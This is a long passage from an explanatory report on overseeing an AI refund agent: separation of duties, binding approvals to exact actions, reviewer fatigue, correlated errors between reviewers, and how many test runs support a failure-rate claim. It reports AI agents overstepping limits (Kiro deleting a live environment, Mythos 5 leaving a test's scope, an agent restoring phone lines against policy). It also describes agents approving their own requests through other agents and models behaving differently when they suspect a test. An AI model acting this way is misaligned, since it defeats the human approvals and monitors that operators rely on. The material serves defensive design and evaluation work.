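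The shop should limit how often Anna can ask for that decision. Otherwise, she could claim 90 euros for the kettle, then 80, then 70, and work out roughly what Ben paid from the first claim the shop accepts. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 prices. The shop could decide one claim per gift order automatically and pass any others to staff.

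## Keeping proposing, approving and executing separate

The gateway pays Anna's 250 euros only after it finds a matching approval from someone other than the requester. It can't check whether the approver read the request, or whether the approver is a second copy of the agent under another account name. R1 is therefore meaningful only if the shop divides the work so that a different party actually decides.

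### What separation of duties assumes

The division of labour that Clark and Wilson took from accounting rests on three assumptions:

- **Distinct identities.** The system can tell the parties apart, and nobody controls two of them.
- **Independent judgement.** The approver doesn't repeat the proposer's mistake for the same reason.
- **No detour.** The proposer can't obtain the approval by sending the request through another party.

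Employees mostly satisfy these assumptions without anyone arranging it. Two clerks have separate logins and check an invoice independently, and a clerk who wants a false invoice approved has to find a colleague willing to risk their job.

Agents weaken all three. An agent often works under the account of the person who started it, so the log shows one identity even though two parties acted. A harness can also start a second agent within seconds and give it a new account, but the two agents' judgements are hardly independent if both run the same model on the same ticket. An agent that can message other agents can also ask one of them to approve its request. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analysis saying that people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other".

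### By role or per transaction

One way to separate duties is to assign each account's permissions in advance. The refund agent's account may propose refunds but never approve them, and only certain staff accounts may approve. A reviewer can check this rule in a table of permissions, and the rule holds on every execution path. This method doesn't help when one person holds both roles, as in a small shop where the same three people answer tickets and approve refunds.

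The alternative is to check on each request that the proposer and approver are different people. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, lets a reviewer approve any version except one they wrote. It enforces this rule in the API that changes a document's status, so a bug in the user interface can't bypass the check. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) combines both methods. A proposed trade that breaches an investment mandate waits for approval from someone who has the right to override the mandate and didn't submit the trade.

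Comparing the proposer's name with the approver's can still miss self-approval through an agent. Suppose Carla, who works at the refund desk, tells the agent to refund her own 400-euro order and then approves the refund herself. The role check passes because an agent proposed the refund and a member of staff approved it. The name comparison also passes because the agent's account isn't Carla's. GitHub's rule for this situation is that someone who asks Copilot, its coding assistant, to write a change may approve the result, but their approval doesn't count towards the required number.

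R1 needs the same treatment. "The requester" should mean everyone who contributed to the request: the customer, the agent, any agent that passed work to it, and any staff member who gave it instructions on the ticket. The shop's own code has to keep this list, because an agent could leave a name out.

### R1 as a procedure

| Duty | Who holds it | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The refund agent | Approve, or edit a request after submitting it |
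| Approve | A member of staff who isn't on the list of requesters | Change the amount or the account, or pay |
| Execute | The payment service | Create or alter a request |
| Audit | The bookkeeper, helped by ordinary code | Propose, approve, pay or edit the log |

For Anna's ticket, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent requests approval for 250 euros on order 5562. An approval service, which is ordinary code, adds the account, the price and any earlier refunds from the shop's records and stores the request under a number.
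2. The service offers the request to staff who aren't on the list of requesters.
3. A member of staff reads it and decides, using a login that the agent can't reach. If they think 200 euros would be fairer, they decline, and the agent submits a new request.
4. The payment service pays exactly what the stored request says and marks the approval as used.
5. Each step adds an entry to a log. The bookkeeper regularly compares the payments with the approvals.

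If nobody answers, the request expires. Jing's system also treats silence as a refusal.

The approval service has to write what the approver sees, because the agent's description may leave something out. In one example from *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), 15 current language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved a harmful action when they saw the agent's description of it, and all 15 refused when ordinary code displayed the action itself.

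Even an accurate display of the next action may not be enough, because the harm can lie in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoices.

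The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of them to decide on 12 requests, half of which were unsafe to approve.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
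| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seems to help further, but with 20 people per group the difference could be chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe cases with each of the two fuller displays.

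Anna's request could therefore read: "Pay 250 euros to account 20817 for order 5562, a coffee machine that cost 320 euros. No earlier refunds." The refund terms and Anna's own words would appear below it, followed by the agent's reasons in a clearly labelled box.

The audit needs its own protection. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) puts it under a different authority from daily operations, because a log is weaker evidence when the agents it covers also control the log, its keys and the assessment. Even a log that nobody has tampered with can have gaps. Jing's log lost 9.66% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did, until he added a lock. The refund desk could number its entries so that the bookkeeper notices if one is missing.

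### When the action changes after approval

Suppose the approval service stored only the words "ticket 4711: approved". A member of staff approves 250 euros. Anna later writes again to say the machine is now completely dead, and the agent submits a payment of 320 euros. The gateway finds an approval for the ticket and lets the payment through. The agent has paid an amount nobody approved, even though everyone kept to their role.

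European payment law addresses the same problem in online payments through *dynamic linking*. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid.

The refund desk can link an approval to its request with a fingerprint,

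*h* = H(request number, order, account, amount, expiry),

where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. The approval service stores *h* with the decision, and the gateway computes it again from the payment it is about to make. A payment of 320 euros gives a different result, so the gateway refuses it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) does this for agents that work in a web browser: it records the recipient and the amount at approval, compares them with the outgoing request, and asks the user again if they differ. A simpler arrangement is for the agent to send only the request number. The gateway then pays from the stored request, and the agent has no chance to supply a new amount.

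Many agent products lack a link between what was approved and what runs. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this link in eight of the runtimes they examined, and in four of those, what runs could still change after approval.

When the action is to run a program, the approval has to cover the program's text. Otherwise, a staff member who approves "run the refund script" approves whatever the script contains when it runs. Jing tested 31 cases in which someone altered an approved action or misused the approval. Checking the file's exact bytes just before execution raised the number of blocked cases from 19 to 28.

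Marking the approval as used also matters, because a reusable approval for 250 euros could be used four times on a 1,000-euro order without exceeding the price. The link fixes the action, but circumstances can change while the request is waiting. Anna's bank may have returned her money in that time, so the gateway still has to repeat its other checks when it pays.

### How L3M divides the work

L3M, the Amazon runtime that restricts agent-written programs through their types, also separates duties throughout. Eisenach and colleagues' rule is that no party able to author an effect may also authorise it. For example, an agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building software, but only a human can approve it. The approval is a hash of the bytes the human read, including the scripts that the commands call, so any edit to them invalidates the approval. Likewise, an agent can grant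 permissions to agents it creates but never to itself.

A second rule bars a process that reads private data from also sending data out. Developers can follow it by using two agents, one that reads a company's source code but has no network access, and one that searches the web but has no access to the code. If the first agent sends the second a single message padded to exactly *k* bytes, everything the second sends out can reveal at most 8*k* bits about the code. A 200-byte question, for example, can reveal at most 1,600 bits, however long the search takes. The bound assumes that the agents share no other channel, such as the timing of messages, and L3M doesn't enforce it.

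For risky actions that no permission limits in advance, L3M puts a second model between the agent and the human:

1. A reviewer model without tools reads the proposed call and the agent's reason, and judges it safe or not.
2. The agent keeps the call, replaces it with a safer one or withdraws it.
3. If the agent keeps a call that the reviewer rejected, it defends the call and the reviewer judges again. A human decides if they still disagree.

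In the Terminal-Bench tests, only 2.4% of reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that a human would have had to settle. The agents replaced about 6% of the calls with safer ones. Review added a median of 8.6 seconds per call and had no clear effect on the number of tasks solved. Terminal-Bench measures ability, so these figures don't show how many harmful calls the reviewer would catch.

The roles are strictly separated, but the reviewer's judgement may not be independent of the agent's, because L3M uses the agent's own model as the reviewer unless someone configures a smaller one. Eisenach and colleagues treat review as an extra layer and rely on the permissions to set the actual limits.

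### What 313 test cases measured

Jing's system has four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a gate of ordinary code allows it, refuses it or asks a human. An executor runs only what has passed, and an auditor reviews the log. Jing tested the system on 313 cases, some harmless and some harmful. Of the attempts to get around the checks, 117 could have run, and the attack figures below cover those 117.

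| Set-up | Harmful actions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and the operating system's sandbox | 7.7% |

The full system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), because the sandbox blocked some folders that the gate allowed.

The drop from 30.8% to 7.7% comes from the sandbox, which confines a program no matter who approved it. The figures count every request for human approval as granted, on the cautious assumption that an agent might approve its own requests. They therefore show what the gate and the sandbox achieve when the approver always agrees, but despite the study's title, they provide almost no evidence of how much a second party's judgement adds.

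The 7.7% is an estimate from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 (7.6%) had an effect, but they weren't the ones his model had predicted, so the close agreement between the two percentages is partly luck.

The tests uncovered four defects that design review had missed. One made the gate refuse every request on two routes, which looked like strict enforcement. Another allowed approvals to be reused, and the results looked normal until a test tried to use the same approval twice. The refund desk should run that reuse test too, in a copy of the payment system.

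The study has one author and used one computer with one operating system. It also excludes agents that collude, so it doesn't show whether separation still holds when agents fill several of the roles.

### How closely people look

Staff approve refunds at the desk, so R1's effectiveness depends on their attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. This doesn't necessarily mean users are careless, since most commands are harmless. In a separate experiment, a research firm replaced one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

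An automated check, in which a model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that check the default, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But other studies have also found high approval rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40.3% to 66.8% of the prompts in which an agent was overstepping its task, depending on the set-up.

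Many users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

People seem to review decisions more carefully when there are fewer of them and each is larger. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although a rejected plan may be unwanted rather than dangerous. Lowering the refund desk's limit from 200 to 50 euros could therefore backfire, because staff would have more refunds to approve and might check each one less closely. The gateway can reduce their load by refusing clearly invalid requests, such as a refund above the price,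 before they reach staff.

### Whether a second reviewer makes different mistakes

Since people tire, the shop might have a second model approve refunds, or use one alongside its staff. The value of a second reviewer depends on how often both miss the same request. If each misses a share *p* of bad requests and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a problem, both miss it 1% of the time when their misses are independent and 5.5% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, both miss it 10% of the time, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

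Software engineers met this problem long before language models, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, where independent failures would have produced roughly 130 such cases. Programmers who had worked separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

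Language models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they chose wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves. Both studies are more than a year old and neither measured refund approvals, so the shop can't take *ρ* from them, but they do make the hoped-for 1% look unrealistic.

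A person and a model can also miss the same things. Anthropic's counts provide a rough test of this. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Giving the approver different information may help more than using a different model. All 15 of Kodathala and colleagues' approvers accepted the same misleading description, and switching to another model wouldn't have fixed that. At the refund desk, the approver could check the warehouse's record of the returned machine, a record that the agent never sees and Anna can't write.

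### When AI reviews code that AI wrote

Many software teams already let a model act as the second party. Teams usually require someone other than the author to approve each *pull request*, a proposed change to a program's code. In September 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and new changes to the code cancel Copilot's approval, as they do a human reviewer's.

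Copilot also writes code, so a team that lets it approve changes could have the same product writing and approving them. The formula for shared misses would still apply, even though the account names might differ. A team can avoid relying on Copilot's approval by requiring at least one human approval for code that moves money or changes permissions, including the gateway's code.

Human review is no guarantee either, because developers don't always do it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Of these, 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

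### The AWS outage of December 2025

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report on an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which an agent could act without a second person's approval. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes on its own. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The newspaper also described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. It said both tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them and could make changes without the second person's approval that would normally be required.

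Amazon rejected this account the next day. It blamed user error, a misconfigured role, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to Amazon, the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers enquired about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". As TechTarget points out, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

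The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both describe permissions that were too broad. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon is probably right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, which is a reason to apply the limits to both humans and agents.

Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. But it asks the engineer who gave it the task, so the same person requests and approves the action, as when Carla approves her own refund. A second engineer might have questioned a plan to delete a live environment. A role with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion even if that engineer had been too tired to question it.

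The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a "peer", or whether the new review covers access by agents. If another agent working for the same engineer counts, the rule adds a step but still doesn't require a second party.

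## Measuring what cannot be enumerated

Staff approve refunds above 200 euros, but below that limit the refund agent decides alone whether the terms allow a payment. The gateway can't check whether the agent judged a half-delivered parcel correctly. To find out how often the agent breaks R5, the shop needs people to check many of its decisions. The result is a statistical claim, for example that fewer than 1 in 1,000 tickets end in a refund the terms don't allow.

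### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the agent breaks R5 on a share *p* of tickets, and the shop tests it on *n* tickets drawn at random. If the runs are independent, all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a hundred runs would all be clean about 90% of the time, so a hundred clean runs are hardly evidence of a lower rate. The test has to be long enough that an agent this bad would rarely pass. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of being fooled, which gives

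(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. For *p* = 0.001, the exact answer is 2,995 runs. If all of them are clean, the shop can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that an agent with a higher rate would have passed the test less than 5% of the time.

If the shop receives 40,000 tickets a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 40 wrong refunds, which cost at most 8,000 euros because each is limited to 200 euros. The 2,995 test tickets are easy to run, but someone who knows the refund terms has to judge every result, which takes about 150 hours at three minutes each.

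The people who judge the results also make mistakes. If they overlook one wrong refund in five, the shop needs 3,744 clean runs for the same claim. AISI similarly warns that the automated monitor it built to find cheating in its tests may miss some cases, so the measured rates are lower bounds. Searches for rare events can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model had broken into real systems. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a failure rate, because the wider search deliberately included many transcripts from unrelated tests.

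The shop also has to decide what to count. If only one ticket in 20 contains a claim the terms don't allow, 2,995 tickets include about 150 such claims. If the agent pays none of them, the test shows only that it pays fewer than about 1 in 50. To show that it pays fewer than 1 in 1,000, the shop needs 2,995 tickets that all contain such claims, and the agent must pay none of them.

### What one failure changes

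If one run out of 2,995 fails, the shop can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 630. To get back to 1 in 1,000 with one failure allowed, the test must satisfy

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) ≤ 0.05,

where the second term is the probability of exactly one failure. The smallest solution is 4,742 runs.

The shop has to choose between the two tests beforehand. If it plans 2,995 runs and adds another 1,747 only when one of them fails, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 gets two chances to pass, and will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the shop rewrites the prompt after the failure, it has a new agent with no test runs.

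Even a short test is informative when failures are common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. If Mythos 5 had stayed within scope in all 43 runs, the test would have shown only that the rate was below about 7%.

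### The limits engineers reached in 1993

Aircraft and nuclear plants need much lower failure rates than a refund desk does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined whether testing can establish such low rates. Conventional software gives the same output for the same input and state, but its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures can be treated as random events. Butler and Finelli therefore used the formula above.

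They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If a tester runs one copy until it fails, the expected wait is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait is still 114 years, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

One proposed shortcut was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to be reliable enough for flight, and that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. A shop that improves its prompt after every bad refund can't rely on this kind of extrapolation either.

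Another proposal was to combine several programs and multiply their failure rates. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in 100 million hours. The true rate might be once in 100,000 hours, over 300 times worse, and a year of testing would probably still show no joint failure. The same problem applies to an agent and a second model that checks it. If each is wrong on 1 ticket in 1,000, the shop would need about three million runs of the pair to claim a joint rate of 1 in a million.

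Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a Bayesian argument, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with each run. A simple version treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

For *m* = *n*, this is about one half. After 2,995 clean runs, the shop would therefore have an even chance of seeing a failure in the next 2,995 tickets, and only a 7% chance of getting through a year of 40,000 tickets without one. A shop could start from a more favourable belief if it had good reasons, from outside the test, to expect a low failure rate.

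Engineers broadly accept these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

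Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even the one-in-a-billion target takes only 1.3 years. A refund desk is also slow enough to qualify. A thousand copies of the agent could process three million test tickets in about two days at a minute per ticket. But Butler and Finelli also warned that testers have to determine whether each answer is correct. For three million tickets, that would take staff 150,000 hours, or close to 90 years of full-time work.

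They saw two options, either to accept a level of reliability that tests can demonstrate or to give up on demonstrating it by experiment. The shop can take the first option for R5 because the permissions and the gateway keep each mistake small. But test results alone, however good, cannot support a claim that an agent will practically never do something, such as send out the whole customer database. That claim needs a monitor, or an agent that lacks the permission.

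### When the calculation stops being valid

All these numbers depend on the test tickets being a random sample of the tickets the agent will receive, and old tickets stop being one when customers start complaining about different things. Suppose a new product line brings in a kind of complaint that the test didn't include, and these complaints soon make up a tenth of all tickets. The agent could get all of them wrong, so the shop can now claim only that the failure rate is below 10.1%. Ge and colleagues found that controlled evaluations of agents are common but evidence from sustained operation is more limited, so there is little experience of how well test results hold up.

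Attackers' tickets cannbe sampled at random, because a dishonest customer who finds a wording that works will use it again and may post it online. A ticket that nobody would have written by chance could then arrive every day. Nearly 3,000 clean runs on ordinary tickets do not show how the system would handle the worst possible ticket. The shop can hire people to search for such wordings, but if they find none, that is only weak evidence that none exist, as it was with Anderson's tiger teams. The limit of one payment per order gives a stronger guarantee, because it holds whatever the ticket says.

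Independence is easy to lose without noticing. Suppose the shop has 300 old tickets and runs each of them ten times. That makes 3,000 runs, but a ticket that confuses the agent once is likely to confuse it again. Statisticians use a rough correction for this,

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of runs per ticket and *ρ* the correlation between runs of the same ticket. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 545, which supports a claim of 1 in 180 instead of 1 in 1,000. New tickets are therefore worth more than repeats. Runs can also affect each other directly, as when agents in AISI's cyber tests reused an earlier agent's accounts.

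Finally, the count applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. If the provider updates the model every two months and the shop repeats the full test each time, its staff will spend 900 hours a year judging test tickets. The shop could instead choose a provider that keeps old versions available, or run a shorter test after small changes and make a weaker claim.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

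A failure rate averaged over many tickets doesn't show whether the agent treats the same ticket the same way twice. Developers often report pass@*k*, the chance that an agent solves a task at least once in *k* attempts. This measure suits a programmer who can run all the attempts and keep one that works. τ-bench, the customer service benchmark used in *The Verifier Tax*, introduced a stricter measure called pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

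If a task has been run *n* times with *c* successes, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a ticket that the agent handled correctly in nine runs out of ten, pass^4 is 126/210, or 60%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely on this measure. Suppose Agent A handles each ticket correctly 90% of the time, while Agent B always handles the same 90% of tickets correctly and always fails on the other 10%.

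| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs (pass@8) | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight runs (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

The shop would probably prefer agent B. Its mistakes are repeatable, so staff can find out which kinds of tickets cause them and handle those themselves, whereas agent A might fail on any ticket. A customer with an undeserved claim could also exploit agent A by resending the ticket after each refusal. Over eight attempts, the chance of at least one payment is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. For such claims, R5 requires the agent to be right every time, unless the harness allows only one decision per order.

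The shop has to record whether each run was correct as well as whether the runs agreed. The variation Yagubyan measured in 2026 didn't predict failure, and the models in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* were usually wrong on the hard tasks they handled consistently. An agent like that would look reliable to anyone who only compared its runs, but its pass^*k* would be low.

The shop can also combine pass^*k* with what Dantas and colleagues call the *safe success rate*, which counts only tasks completed correctly and within the rules. A correct refund then counts as a failure if it was paid before the identity check.

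### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a pump or a payment program, a language model may recognise a test from its wording or made-up names and behave differently than it would in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

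If the refund agent suspected a test as often as in AISI's alignment tests, only about 120 of 2,995 test runs would show how it behaves when it expresses no suspicion. If all 120 were clean, the shop could claim a failure rate below 1 in 40 for such runs. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 75,000 test runs in total. Even this is optimistic, since a model may suspect a test without writing so. However, an ordinary complaint about a kettle probably looks less suspicious than an alignment test, and suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves.

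Whether a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use seems to depend on the model and on what it thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in comparable real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in production, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming an objective for the test changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect objectives shifted them in opposite directions.

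A small experiment on another model found a large effect in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, adding the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this, used one task chosen as likely to show a change, and calls the findings very tentative. They don't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because peralice told the model what the benchmark measures as well as that it was in one.

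Developers have measured how often models suspect they are being tested, but they have measured less thoroughly how that suspicion affects behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, recognizing a test, from *evaluation invariance*, behaving the same whether or not it is a test. An invariant model could recognize every test without making the results less useful. Anthropic reports that in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, however, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes behavior.

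Without such an estimate, people can read the same result in different ways. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers replayed the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

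Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it believed it was in a simulation. A test that finds no undesired behavior deserves less weight if the model was suspicious, since the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

The shop can measure invariance by running the same tickets with and without a sentence announcing a test of refund decisions. With about 3,000 runs in each group, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 5 failures per 1,000. Replaying real tickets through the normal harness, with only the final payment disconnected, gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI uses a mixture of methods for similar reasons, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial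 audits.

The most direct evidence comes from decisions the agent has already made on live tickets. If the bookkeeper checks 60 of them at random each week, which takes three hours, the shop will have its 2,995 runs in 50 weeks. The tickets are real, so there is no artificial test for the model to detect. But every failure the bookkeeper finds is a refund the shop has already paid. The shop can tolerate a mistake of up to 200 euros but not one that nobody can undo, so it still needs a test before release.

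### What a given number of runs supports

The figures below are upper limits at 95% confidence. They apply when the runs are independent and use one version of the agent, the test tickets are like those it will receive, and every run is judged correctly. They also depend on the agent behaving in tests as it does in use. No row covers tickets written to deceive the agent.

| Runs | Failure rate if no run fails | Failure rate if one run fails | Wrong refunds per 40,000 tickets if no run fails | Time to judge the runs |
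|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 3,800 | 1.5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 400 | 15 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 40 | 150 hours |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 4 | 1,500 hours |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.00016% | 0.04 | 150,000 hours |

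## Writing the assurance case and keeping it valid

A count of clean runs supports R5 only if someone can say which version of the agent ran, where the test tickets came from and who judged the results. An *assurance case* puts this in writing. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. It has five parts:

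- the claim, worded so that an observation could refute it
- the context, meaning the versions, uses and definitions for which the claim holds
- the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim
- the evidence
- the remaining doubt, including every assumption that nobody has tested

### How strong a claim the evidence allows

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes claims by scope. An exact claim covers every run under stated assumptions. A suite claim covers only a named set of test runs, and a risk claim gives an upper bound on the probability of a breach for a stated kind of input. The gateway enforces R1, so R1 can have an exact claim, but R5 can only have a risk claim.

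Huang examined 456 recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, served simulated customers of a phone company. One company rule forbids restoring a phone line once the records show that its contract has ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only the outcome.

Huang then replayed the recorded calls through a gate that refuses such restorations, and it refused all 30. With the gate, the rule holds without exception, provided every call passes through the gate and the gate keeps the contract record. But adding the gate makes the agent a different system. Nobody let the agent continue after a refusal, so there is no evidence about how well the gated system follows the company's 19 other rules.

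### The case for R1

The shop's claim is that no refund takes the total refunded on an order above 200 euros unless a member of staff who had no part in the request has approved that amount for that order. The context is the refund desk as installed on a given date, with its gateway, policy and four payment routes.

The reasoning has three steps:

1. Every refund passes through the gateway.
2. Above the limit, the gateway pays only if it finds an unused approval for this order and amount.
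3. Only a member of staff who isn't on the list of requesters can create such an approval.

The claim follows if these assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation: no refund avoids the gateway | Only the gateway holds the bank's key; test payments on all four routes failed without approval | A payment on the bank statement that the gateway didn't log |
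| Correct policy: the formal rule matches what the shop means | The 256 tested combinations, and the scenarios that refund staff filled in | A payment that the gateway allowed and staff consider a breach |
| Separate identities: each login belongs to one person, and the list of requesters is complete | Attempts to approve as the agent and as Carla failed; accounts match the staff list | One person with two accounts, or a password the agent can read |
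| Protected log: nobody can alter or delete approvals and earlier refunds | Attempts to edit them from agent and staff accounts failed | A missing entry, or a total that doesn't match the bank's |
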